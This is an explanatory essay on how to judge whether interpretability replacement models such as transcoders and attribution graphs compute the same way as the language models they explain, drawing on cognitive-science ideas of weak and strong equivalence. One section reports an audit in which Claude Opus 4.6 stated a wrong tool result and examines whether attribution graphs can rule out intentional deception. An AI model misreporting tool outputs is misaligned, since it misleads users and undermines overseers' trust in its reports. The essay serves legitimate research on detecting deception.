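# How to judge whether a replacement model works the same way as the neural network it explains

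## What a replacement model is and why a match is in doubt

A replacement model is a more readable model that stands in for all or part of a neural network researchers want to explain. The network being explained is called the target network. It is usually a large language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Anyone with a copy of the target network can print every number in it and follow every multiplication, but following billions of multiplications does not explain how the network works. Researchers therefore build a replacement model from parts that people can label, train it to imitate the target network, and base their explanation on the replacement model.

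An explanation of the replacement model applies to the original network only if both reach their outputs by the same steps, and training the replacement does not guarantee that. Interpretability researchers use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the steps match. Cognitive scientists have long had the same worry about computer programs that simulate human thinking, and they distinguish weak equivalence (the same outputs) from strong equivalence (the same outputs by the same algorithm).

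### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added since. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

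$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it arrives and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its part.

Attention carries information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, called the attention pattern, and copies in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get its update. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A normalisation step usually rescales the stream before attention and before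 the MLP. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

Individual neurons are hard to label, though they seem the natural parts to choose, because a single neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few concepts occur in any one stretch of text, a network can give many more than $d$ concepts their own directions with only slight interference. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte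 and colleagues, who showed that such mixed neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

### From sparse autoencoder to cross-layer transcoder

If concepts correspond to directions rather than individual neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. The sparse autoencoder was the first tool that did this at scale. It converts a vector of activations from the target network into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. It then uses the nonzero ones to rebuild an approximation of the original vector. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the amount of feature activity. Each feature has one direction that it detects and another that it adds to the rebuilt vector. People can often name a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

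A list of active features describes what the network represents at some point, but not how the network got there. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an autoencoder feature tends to be a combination of many neurons. To trace how a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it, a researcher may have to follow all those neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Experiments on a single input avoid this work, but their results apply only to that input. For example, if a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one sentence, the researcher still does not know whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether Polish surnames always do.

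Their remedy, which they published in 2024, was to keep the architecture and change the target. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP, $x$, and predicts the MLP's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The list $z$ holds the feature activations and is usually far longer than $x$. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

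The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true output and the predicted one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all feature activations times a constant $\lambda$ that sets how much accuracy the researcher will give up for fewer active features. Neither term depends on how the MLP computes its output.

The replacement makes the connections between features simple. At a given token position, an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one equals the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of the direction it writes and the direction the later feature detects. This dot product is fixed once training ends, so the strength of the connection is the same for every text. Dunefsky and colleagues also identified a feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, from its weights alone. The tokens that raised its activation most included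 "kowski", "owsky", "zyk" and "chenko".

Transcoders also seem to find better features than autoencoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a test network whose true features were known in advance. The directions the transcoder wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones (1 would be a perfect match), against 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder. The same transcoder reproduced its target's output almost perfectly, with a normalised error of 0.01, even though its features matched the true ones only roughly.

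In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for models of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In late layers, about half of the active features each detected and wrote nearly the same directions as a single MLP neuron. At their strongest activations, neurons also scored about as well as transcoder features on interpretability. The remaining transcoder features varied more from one training run to the next, and they did not match the MLP's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Many of them were still easy to interpret, so a feature can evidently have a clear label without having a stable counterpart in the layer it is meant to describe.

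A transcoder replaces one MLP. With a separate transcoder at every layer, the same concept tends to reappear layer after layer, and a diagram of the computation fills up with copies. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, work from the AI company Anthropic, dealt with this by training a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is a sum over every layer up to that point,

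$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. The loss again adds reconstruction error, now over all layers together, to a sparsity penalty. That penalty levels off as an activation grows, which brings it closer to a plain count of active features. The design is expensive, since a network of $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ sets of output weights. The largest versions had 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with averages of 88 and 235 active per token.

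Shortening a diagram can make it less faithful to the network. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at the first layer. But the longer diagram also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature strengthened each other through later layers. The cross-layer diagram leaves out this mutual reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the target network does work that way, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it.

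### The local replacement model and its attribution graph

Swapping every MLP for its reconstruction gives a complete replacement model that can run on any text. It is not yet a good substitute for the target network, because small errors at one layer feed into the next and grow. With the largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the target network's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were drawn from cases where the target network predicted the next token correctly but without very high confidence.

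To get closer, researchers build a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only:

1. They run the target network on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the scaling factors of its normalisation steps and the output of every MLP.
2. They put the cross-layer transcoder in place of the MLPs and freeze the attention patterns and scaling factors at the recorded values.
3. At each layer and token position they subtract the transcoder's output from the true MLP output and add the difference back in as a constant. This correction is the error node.

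If the true MLP output is 5.0 and the transcoder gives 4.2, the error node adds the missing 0.8, and this correction stays fixed even if the rest of the computation changes. With these corrections, all the activations and output scores exactly equal those of the target network, but this would be true even with a bad transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues say explicitly that the exact match does not guarantee shared mechanisms. They compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point and drifts away from it farther from that point.

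Freezing has a second purpose. With attention and normalisation held constant, the only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds at which features switch on, so the total input to any feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts. An attribution graph is a drawing of these sums. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

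$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct linear routes between the two. A feature with activation 2 and a weight of 0.3 onto a later feature contributes 0.6 to it. Error nodes have outgoing edges and no incoming ones, so a trail that leads back to an error node stops there.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning procedure keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. At the default settings, it removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

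*Circuit Tracing* examines how the 18-layer model completes an invented acronym. Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model produced "DAG". In the graph, three paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and all three meet at features that promote "DAG" as a whole. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word matters mainly by shaping the attention patterns, which the method freezes and does not explain. In some cases, the graph therefore omits the whole explanation. For a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the predicted "Sally" but does not show why the network attended to the earlier one.

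Other groups have since rebuilt the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, describe a graph for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Features for Texas become active first, then features that promote "Austin", though some connections go directly from Dallas to Austin. They call such graphs execution traces because each one records a single run rather than a general procedure.

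### From what a layer holds to what it does

In the informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), Anthropic researcher Chris Olah writes that he had underestimated how radical the step from autoencoders to transcoders was. An autoencoder models representation by taking a vector that the target network produced and rewriting it in other terms. If those terms are readable and add up to the right vector, they describe its contents, however clumsily, without implying anything about how the network computed it. A transcoder instead models the computation, putting its own steps between the MLP's input and output, and those steps can be wrong even when the output is right.

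Olah's claim that a good description of a representation will not mislead anyone is slightly too strong. Barez and colleagues note that several different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations equally well, and that a readable feature may play no causal part in the network. But these errors concern which features to use in the description, and only a model of the computation can replace the network's true sequence of steps with a false one.

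Sorting algorithms, which Olah mentions as the classic case, make the difference easy to see. Insertion sort goes through a list from left to right and slides each number into its place among those to its left. Selection sort looks for the smallest number that remains and swaps it into the next free position at the front. Here are both at work on the same list:

| | Insertion sort | Selection sort |
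|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 4 1 2 | 3 4 1 2 |
| After pass 1 | 3 4 1 2 | 1 4 3 2 |
| After pass 2 | 1 3 4 2 | 1 2 3 4 |
| After pass 3 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |

Selection sort and insertion sort produce the same output for every list of numbers, so comparing their outputs can't tell them apart. Someone who mistakes one for the other will still make false predictions. After the first pass, selection sort has always put the smallest number in front, while insertion sort may not have. On a list of 1,000 numbers already in order, selection sort makes 499,500 comparisons and insertion sort makes 999.

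Transcoders have less freedom than this, as Olah points out. A cross-layer transcoder has to reproduce the MLP output at every layer, and two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same program. But one MLP is a large step involving thousands of neurons, so a transcoder can match its output while computing it differently. Olah shows this with a tiny target network that computes absolute values. When one data point recurred often in the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that detected that point and produced its answer directly. The target network has no such feature. The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut because it needs only one active feature, while reproducing the target's computation needs three.

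Something similar may be happening with arithmetic in full-size models. Attribution graphs for addition show features that behave like entries in a lookup table, such as one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Other researchers, who studied the representations, have found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders break up such geometric structure because their training rewards them for preserving information, not shape. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since the lookup features in *Circuit Tracing* look like coarse and fine versions of the same periodic scheme, but the graph alone does not establish how the model adds.

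### A safety claim that depends on the match

An attribution graph primarily explains the replacement model, rather than the original network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares this to biology, where a finding about a model organism, such as a laboratory mouse, holds for another animal only so far as the two are alike in the relevant way. The distinction matters little in a study of acronyms, but it matters more when the same kind of graph is used to decide whether a model was deceiving its users, as developers have begun to do.

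Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes such a case. During an audit, testers gave the model a mathematical problem and a tool that returned 492, when the correct answer was 491. The model stated that the tool had returned 491. Investigators first found features related to bugs and deception in the model's internal activity, so they asked whether it was misreporting the result on purpose. They then computed an attribution graph using crosscoders, which are related to the cross-layer transcoder and learn features shared across several layers. The graph showed two competing paths. One led from the tool's output and favoured 492. The other led from an answer the model had computed while reading the question, before it called the tool, and this path determined what the model reported. Anthropic concluded that the false report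 came from this earlier computation and not from any intention to deceive.

That conclusion is about the steps inside Claude Opus 4.6, but the evidence for those steps comes from a graph of its replacement model. Suppose that activity related to deception helped Opus 4.6 select 491, while training gave the replacement model a simpler path through the precomputed answer. Both would still output 491 on this prompt. This possibility matters because features related to deception did become active right after the model gave its answer, and Anthropic infers that the model then registered the report as misleading. If the replacement model is wrong about whether deception came into play before or after Opus 4.6 produced its answer, the graph no longer supports the finding of no intentional deception.

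## Deciding what has to match: outputs, algorithm or architecture

To judge whether the replacement model of Claude Opus 4.6 works like the original, we first have to decide how alike the two must be. Three possible standards come from cognitive science. The weakest requires only that both models give the same answers. A stricter one also requires that they follow the same sequence of steps, and the strictest adds that they carry out those steps with the same built-in operations.

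### Equal outputs

In the cognitive science textbook *Mind, Body, World*, Dawson (2013) explains that two systems are weakly equivalent if their outputs match, regardless of what happens inside them. Infinitely many algorithms can compute the same function, so weakly equivalent systems may have nothing else in common.

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of weak equivalence in 1950. A judge converses by teletype with a person and with a program. If the judge cannot tell which is which, Turing would credit the program with intelligence. PARRY, an early program that imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia, shows how little a pass reveals about the program. It kept running values for fear, anger and mistrust, which changed during the conversation and influenced its replies. In a 1972 study by Colby and colleagues, psychiatrists interviewed PARRY and real patients by teletype. Forty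 practising psychiatrists then read the transcripts and did no better than chance at telling them apart.

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, contained no theory of understanding, whereas PARRY contained a rough theory of how paranoia affects speech. ELIZA looked for keywords in each sentence the user typed and put fragments of the sentence into ready-made templates. Its most famous version imitated a psychotherapist, and some users were very hard to convince that they weren't talking to a human. Weizenbaum thought the users supplied most of the meaning in these conversations. A judge who sees only transcripts can't tell that one program contains a theory and the other doesn't. Dawson concludes that passing the Turing test is necessary but not sufficient for a valid model of the mind.

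Training a transcoder involves the same kind of comparison, one layer at a time, since the reconstruction error depends only on outputs. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) likewise points out that the same outer behaviour is compatible with many inner structures, so researchers can find out the brain's architecture only by examining brains. Researchers can easily look inside a language model, but they still have to decide which of its numbers the replacement model has to match.

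### The same algorithm on the same architecture

The stricter standard comes from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. In a short definition, Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, describes a strongly equivalent theory as one that gives the algorithm by which a person produces the behaviour. Dawson sets out the full version, which has three conditions:

1. The two systems compute the same function, so they are weakly equivalent.
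2. They compute it with the same algorithm.
3. They run that algorithm on the same functional architecture.

The functional architecture consists of the basic operations and storage built into a system. Pylyshyn illustrates it with arithmetic. A computer typically adds numbers in binary, using special operations that shift digits, while a child adds them using the method learned in school. Both get the right sums, but a program that relies on the computer's operations doesn't model how the child adds. To model that, a researcher first has to know which operations are built into the child's mind.

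Two devices can have the same functional architecture but different hardware. Dawson gives the example of the telegraph relay, a switch that one circuit uses to control another. Charles Grafton Page's relay used an electromagnet. Thomas Edison got around the patent by building one with a rotating chalk drum, whose friction against a wire changed when current flowed. Edison's relay fitted in place of Page's and did the same job, so the physical difference would not count against strong equivalence. Dawson also imagines two circuits that combine the same logical operations in the same arrangement. In one, a special relay performs each operation; in the other, simpler switches for NOT, AND and OR combine to perform each operation. These circuits differ in architecture, even though they share a function and a logical plan.

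The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis: the computational level (what function a system computes), the algorithmic level (by what steps) and the implementational level (in what physical material). Weak equivalence is agreement at the computational level, and strong equivalence also requires agreement at the algorithmic level. However, the algorithmic level does not specify what the steps are made of. Cooper and Peebles (2015) argue that researchers also need an architecture, which constrains how the system divides into interacting subfunctions.

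Pylyshyn's argument for including the architecture is that every algorithm presupposes one. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, he considers a program that finds an item in a table by going straight to its address. A machine that stores its symbols in a line on a tape cannot run this program directly, because it has no operation for jumping to an address. It can imitate a machine that does by making many small movements along the tape, but Pylyshyn says that only the imitated machine then runs the algorithm directly. Similarly, if a target network needs hundreds of neurons to do what a transcoder does with one feature, the network at best emulates that feature.

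A reliable pattern in a system's behaviour may also come from what the system processes rather than from its architecture. Pylyshyn imagines a box that emits electrical spikes. A double spike usually comes before a single one, and the order reverses only after a particular sequence of long and short pulses. A program that predicts this would be easy to write but would reveal almost nothing about the box. The box is transmitting English in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box transmitted French or German, the pattern would disappear. Similarly, Olah's transcoder for absolute values learned a feature for a frequently repeated data point, although the repetition was in the training data and not in the target network.

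### Flanagan's two rules

"The same algorithm" is still too vague for a judge to apply. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, gives a more exact definition. Two procedures, $P_1$ and $P_2$, are strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent and meet two further conditions on any system that can execute both:

- For every intermediate state $S$ that the system occupies in executing $P_1$, there is exactly one corresponding state $f(S)$ that it would occupy in executing $P_2$.
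- If the system would go from $S_1$ to $S_2$ in executing $P_1$, it would go from $f(S_1)$ to $f(S_2)$ in executing $P_2$.

The definition compares both procedures on one system, so the architecture stays constant. Procedures that differ only in labelling still count as the same. For example, swapping two neurons in an MLP along with their weights changes every printed list of activations, but each old state still has exactly one counterpart and the transitions between states are the same.

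Buller uses the definition to answer the philosopher Owen Flanagan, who had described a computer that outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. An observer guesses that it follows this rule:

$$(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5) + n$$

For the inputs 1 to 5, one of the brackets is zero, so the output equals the input. For 6, the product is 120 and the output is 126. The rule predicts 727 for input 7 and 2,528 for input 8, and the computer duly produces both. Then the programmer explains that the machine really ends each calculation by adding $(2n - n)$ instead of $n$. The two rules can never disagree about an output, but they reach it differently. For input 7:

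| | Rule ending in $+n$ | Rule ending in $+(2n-n)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the brackets | 720 | 720 |
| Double the input | no such step | 14 |
| Subtract the input | no such step | 7 |
| Add to the product | 727 | 727 |

Flanagan thought it was probably too strict to require that an explanation describe the real process. He would have accepted both rules as explanations of the computer's behaviour, since they are "functionally equivalent". Buller replies that this phrase has two meanings. The rules are equivalent in their inputs and outputs but not in their intermediate states. Either rule can be used to work out an answer, but they contradict each other as hypotheses about a particular machine, because only one is true of the states it passes through. Buller grants that both are explanations in a loose sense, as Ptolemy's astronomy explained why planets sometimes seem to move backwards,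 but it doesn't follow that astronomers should accept both Ptolemy and Copernicus.

Buller argues that a computational theory describes a sequence of rule-governed steps on symbols, so a theory with different steps describes a different process. This is his answer to a defence Flanagan's supporters could make, that the rules are only two notations for one process, as when physicists describe the same motion with different equations. The answer works even better for a neural network than for a mind, because the activation of every neuron in the target network is a plain fact, just like whether a 14 appears in the computer's memory. Flanagan's tolerance is still reasonable for someone who only wants to predict outputs, but not when the question is about something that happens while the network computes the output, as it was in the Opus 4.6 audit.

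A judge also can't simply choose the shorter rule. Buller points out that this would assume the system works efficiently, and he cites an experiment by Saul Sternberg that suggests people keep searching a short memorised list to the end even after finding the item they want. The same caution applies to transcoders, because the sparsity penalty makes them economical even if the target network is not.

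Even in Flanagan's example, the verdict depends on what one decides to count as a step. Buller treats the doubling and the subtraction as separate steps. If a judge counted everything between the product and the final sum as one step, both rules would pass through 720 and then 727, so they would be strongly equivalent.

### What counts as one step

By design, a transcoder does not have exactly the same architecture as the target network, because its features replace the MLP's neurons. A cross-layer transcoder also changes the connections. In the target network, an early MLP can affect a later MLP's output only by changing the later one's input, but a cross-layer feature adds to that output directly. If the architecture condition required identical neurons and connections, a judge could reject every transcoder without testing it.

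The philosopher David Chalmers's account of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation allows a coarser comparison. According to *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, it must be possible to group the system's physical states into types that correspond one-to-one with the states of the computation. Whenever the computation moves from one state to another, a physical state of the first type must cause one of the second. Someone comparing two networks can group their activations in a similar way, but the choice of grouping can change whether the networks count as matching.

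Suppose a layer in a target network receives two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It does this with two neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

A replacement model computes the same output from two features:

$$g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \qquad g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a), \qquad y = g_1 + g_2$$

| $a$, $b$ | Target neurons $h_1$, $h_2$ | Replacement features $g_1$, $g_2$ | Output of both |
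|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

If the whole layer counts as one step, the two models match on all four inputs. If the neurons' activations count as states, Buller's mapping fails, because the target's single state (1, 0) would need two counterparts in the replacement. Someone reading the replacement would also wrongly conclude that the layer encodes which of the two inputs is on, when the target's neurons encode only how many are on. The replacement is also sparser, with at most one active feature at a time, so a sparsity penalty would tend to favour it.

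The same thing happens at full size. Take an ideal set of transcoders, one per layer, that reproduces every MLP's output exactly on every input:

| One step is | States that must correspond | Verdict on the ideal transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| The whole network | Input text and output scores | Match, but this is only weak equivalence |
| A block (attention and MLP) | The residual stream after each block | Match |
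| An MLP layer | The residual stream before and after each MLP | Match |
| A neuron | The activation of every neuron | No match |

Real transcoders only approximate the result in the middle rows, except where error nodes force an exact match.

Pylyshyn calls the choice of step the level-of-aggregation problem. He quotes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied human problem solving by asking people to think aloud. They warned that if the steps are too large, the real problem solving may happen inside one of them, and the description will be true but superficial. Steps that are too small will each look arbitrary in their local context, because something at a higher level determines them.

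A recent argument about Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments, shows what happens when the steps are very large. In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) imagine a demon, named after Zenon Pylyshyn, that compares any two tasks without error, using descriptions that include the instructions, the goals and the agent's procedure. For Centaur, every experiment amounts to reading a string of tokens and producing the next one. The demon therefore finds the two experiments identical in all 12,720 possible pairs, and Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur performs one task 160 times and is not a general model of human cognition.

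That conclusion depends on treating a full pass through the network as one step. By the same reasoning, a target network and any replacement model that predicts the next token would use the same procedure, whatever went on inside them. This is the superficial description Newell and Simon warned about. With a finer description, we might find that the network uses different procedures for different experiments, but we would still have to show that any of them resembled what people do.

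Neurons may be too small a unit for comparing architectures. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a single neuron seems to respond erratically because it helps represent many features at once. The neurons would then implement a second architecture whose basic units are features, much as logic gates implement a programming language. A transcoder could have the right architecture at that level even if its neurons differ from the original network's.

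However, that has to be shown separately for each transcoder, and easily labelled features are not enough to show it. Pylyshyn's 1980 article *Computation and cognition* argues that researchers must validate the architecture independently of the algorithm, since otherwise they can keep adjusting the theory to fit whatever they observe. Under one of his tests, an operation is not basic if researchers find meaningful states inside it. By this test, a whole MLP layer is probably too large to count as one basic operation, given how interpretable Shabalin and Piotrowski found single neurons at their strongest activations. But the transcoder features that matched no single neuron are also doubtful candidates for basic operations, because they were less stable between training runs. The right unit may therefore be a neuron in some places and a group of neurons in others.

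Pylyshyn's second test is whether an operation stays the same when a person's goals and beliefs change. He calls operations that pass it cognitively impenetrable, and only they can belong to the architecture. The closest equivalent for a language model is whether an operation stays the same from one prompt to another. A trained network's weights stay the same, but the network computes new attention patterns for each text. A local replacement model nonetheless treats those patterns as fixed connections, so part of the algorithm ends up in the architecture, as it did in the graph for "Aunt Sally".

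Pylyshyn acknowledges that neither test is conclusive. There are no necessary and sufficient conditions for a basic operation, and failing to find smaller steps doesn't prove that none exist. In some cases, the choice between comparing layers and comparing neurons may matter less, because a match between layers would guarantee a match between neurons. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) distinguishes weak alignment, in which the activations of two networks agree up to an affine map (a linear transformation plus a constant), from strong alignment, in which individual units match up to reordering and rescaling. It proves that weak alignment across adjacent layers implies strong alignment if the task is hard enough and the networks make real use of their nonlinear functions. But the result is about minimal solutions in networks of similar design, so it may not apply to a transcoder, which is deliberately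 much wider than the layer it replaces.

### A grade between weak and strong

A standard between equal outputs and identical architecture would be useful if the first is too weak and the second too strict. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) propose one for comparing people with AI systems in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*. They rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard equivalence" and set it aside, because a transformer is unlikely to run the same algorithm as a brain and doesn't have to. They keep "weak equivalence" for equal outputs and use "strong equivalence" for the standard in between, so their "strong equivalence" is looser than Pylyshyn's.

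Two systems reach the new middle grade to the extent that they share seven features of problem solving, even if they realise them differently:

- producing attempts and revising them when they fail
- returning to a problem over time and building on earlier work
- tolerating uncertainty and noticing when a question is badly posed
- changing course in response to the material
- judging which problems and moves are worthwhile
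- answering to other people's challenges
- being changed by the work

Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring these features with "process audits", in which an assessor scores how a person or machine behaves throughout a task. In one audit, the assessor asks a question with no single answer and watches whether the solver notices. Richardson and colleagues rate Centaur as at most weakly equivalent to people, partly because it often still predicts people's choices when researchers remove the task instructions or make them misleading.

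Each of the three grades is stricter than the one before only if the middle one also requires equal outputs. Richardson and colleagues describe the middle grade as more demanding than weak equivalence, but they score the seven features separately from the answers, and they say that a solver with a worse answer can score higher. Two solvers could therefore match on all seven features and still give different answers, which would make them strongly equivalent in the new sense but not weakly equivalent.

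Adding that requirement would fix the order of the grades, but it would not help anyone judge a replacement model, because an audit scores what a solver does during a task. If a replacement model gives the same output as its target for every input, and both use the same tools, they will produce the same record of attempts, questions and revisions, apart from random variation. So would an enormous lookup table with the same outputs. Richardson and colleagues do distinguish systems that carry out a process from those that only display it. But their probes, such as new information halfway through a task, are just more inputs, and the lookup table would match the target on those too. The features may still be informative about people and AI agents, whose outputs differ anyway, but they cannot distinguish a target network from a replacement that produces the same outputs in a different way.

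Ideas from Buller and Chalmers can be combined into a more useful intermediate standard for replacement models. The judge first names the internal states that matter to the explanation and specifies which activations count as each state. The two networks must then give the same outputs, and their states must correspond one to one and follow the same transitions. The units they use within a step can differ. Causal abstraction, a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one, makes such mappings precise. The standard still depends on which states the judge chooses, and several rival mechanisms may satisfy it, but it requires the judge to state what has to match.

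For Opus 4.6, the states would have to include the answer it computed in advance, the tool's result and the activity related to deception. The neurons don't have to match, because Anthropic's conclusion was not about neurons. Layers might be small enough steps, but only if the replacement model agreed with the target on altered inputs as well as ordinary ones. To know whether deception helped produce the false report, we have to know what Opus 4.6 would have reported without the activity related to it, and activations with that activity removed may never occur in ordinary text. Models that agree on ordinary inputs can disagree on altered ones. The two small models above give the same output for every combination of 0 and 1, but when both inputs are 0.5, the target outputs 1 and the replacement outputs 0.

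## Testing agreement in outputs and reconstructed activations

Researchers check whether a replacement model produces the same numbers as the target network before asking whether it follows the same steps. Some checks compare the outputs of individual MLP layers, and others compare the final predictions. These checks need little extra computation because training a transcoder already requires most of the activations they use.

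### Reconstruction error

The usual measure for a single layer is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. If $y$ is the true MLP output for a token, $\hat{y}$ the transcoder's version of it and $\bar{y}$ the average output over many tokens, then

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\bar{y}\rVert^2}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 0. A reconstruction that ignores its input and always returns the average output scores 1. Many papers report the fraction of variance explained instead, which is 1 minus the FVU.

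Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for their largest cross-layer transcoder on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the one on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Newer figures for open models are no better. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports 70–80% of variance explained on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, and the best left 27.07% of the variance unexplained. It had about 1.2 million features, against 30 million for the Haiku transcoder, so the comparison is weak evidence about progress in the method.

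An average over layers can hide poor reconstruction in the layers that matter. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer the same number of active features, the FVU was 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last layer. To address this, they set a total of 360 active features per token for the whole network and let the split between layers be learned in training. That lowered the error in the five worst layers by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points and raised it in the last nine layers. More than a third of the variance was still unexplained in the middle layers, where Ameisen and colleagues found the more abstract features.

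How good a reconstruction looks also depends on whether its error is compared with the size of the output or with the output's variance. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that every replacement layer had an error below 0.3 relative to the size of the output, but states only that each explained more than 60% of the variance. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a layer outputs 9 on half of all tokens and 11 on the other half, and its replacement always outputs 10. The error is only a tenth of the typical output, but the replacement explains none of the variance because it misses every change from token to token.

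### Agreement in predictions

To see whether reconstruction errors matter for behaviour, researchers splice the replacement into the target network and look at the predictions. There are three common measures:

- **Added loss.** A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The added loss is the loss with the replacement in place minus the loss without it.
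- **KL divergence.** This compares the full set of probabilities, whatever the next token turns out to be. If $p$ is the target network's distribution and $q$ the replacement's, it equals $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero only if the two are identical.
- **Top-1 agreement.** This is the share of cases in which both models give the highest probability to the same token.

The measures can rank two replacements differently. Suppose the target network gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the first is the one that comes next:

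| | Probabilities | Added loss | KL divergence | Same top token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement A | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0 | 0.041 | Yes |
| Replacement B | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.047 | No |

A and B are about equally close to the target in KL divergence. Only A scores perfectly on the other two measures, even though it swaps the order of the target's second- and third-ranked outputs.

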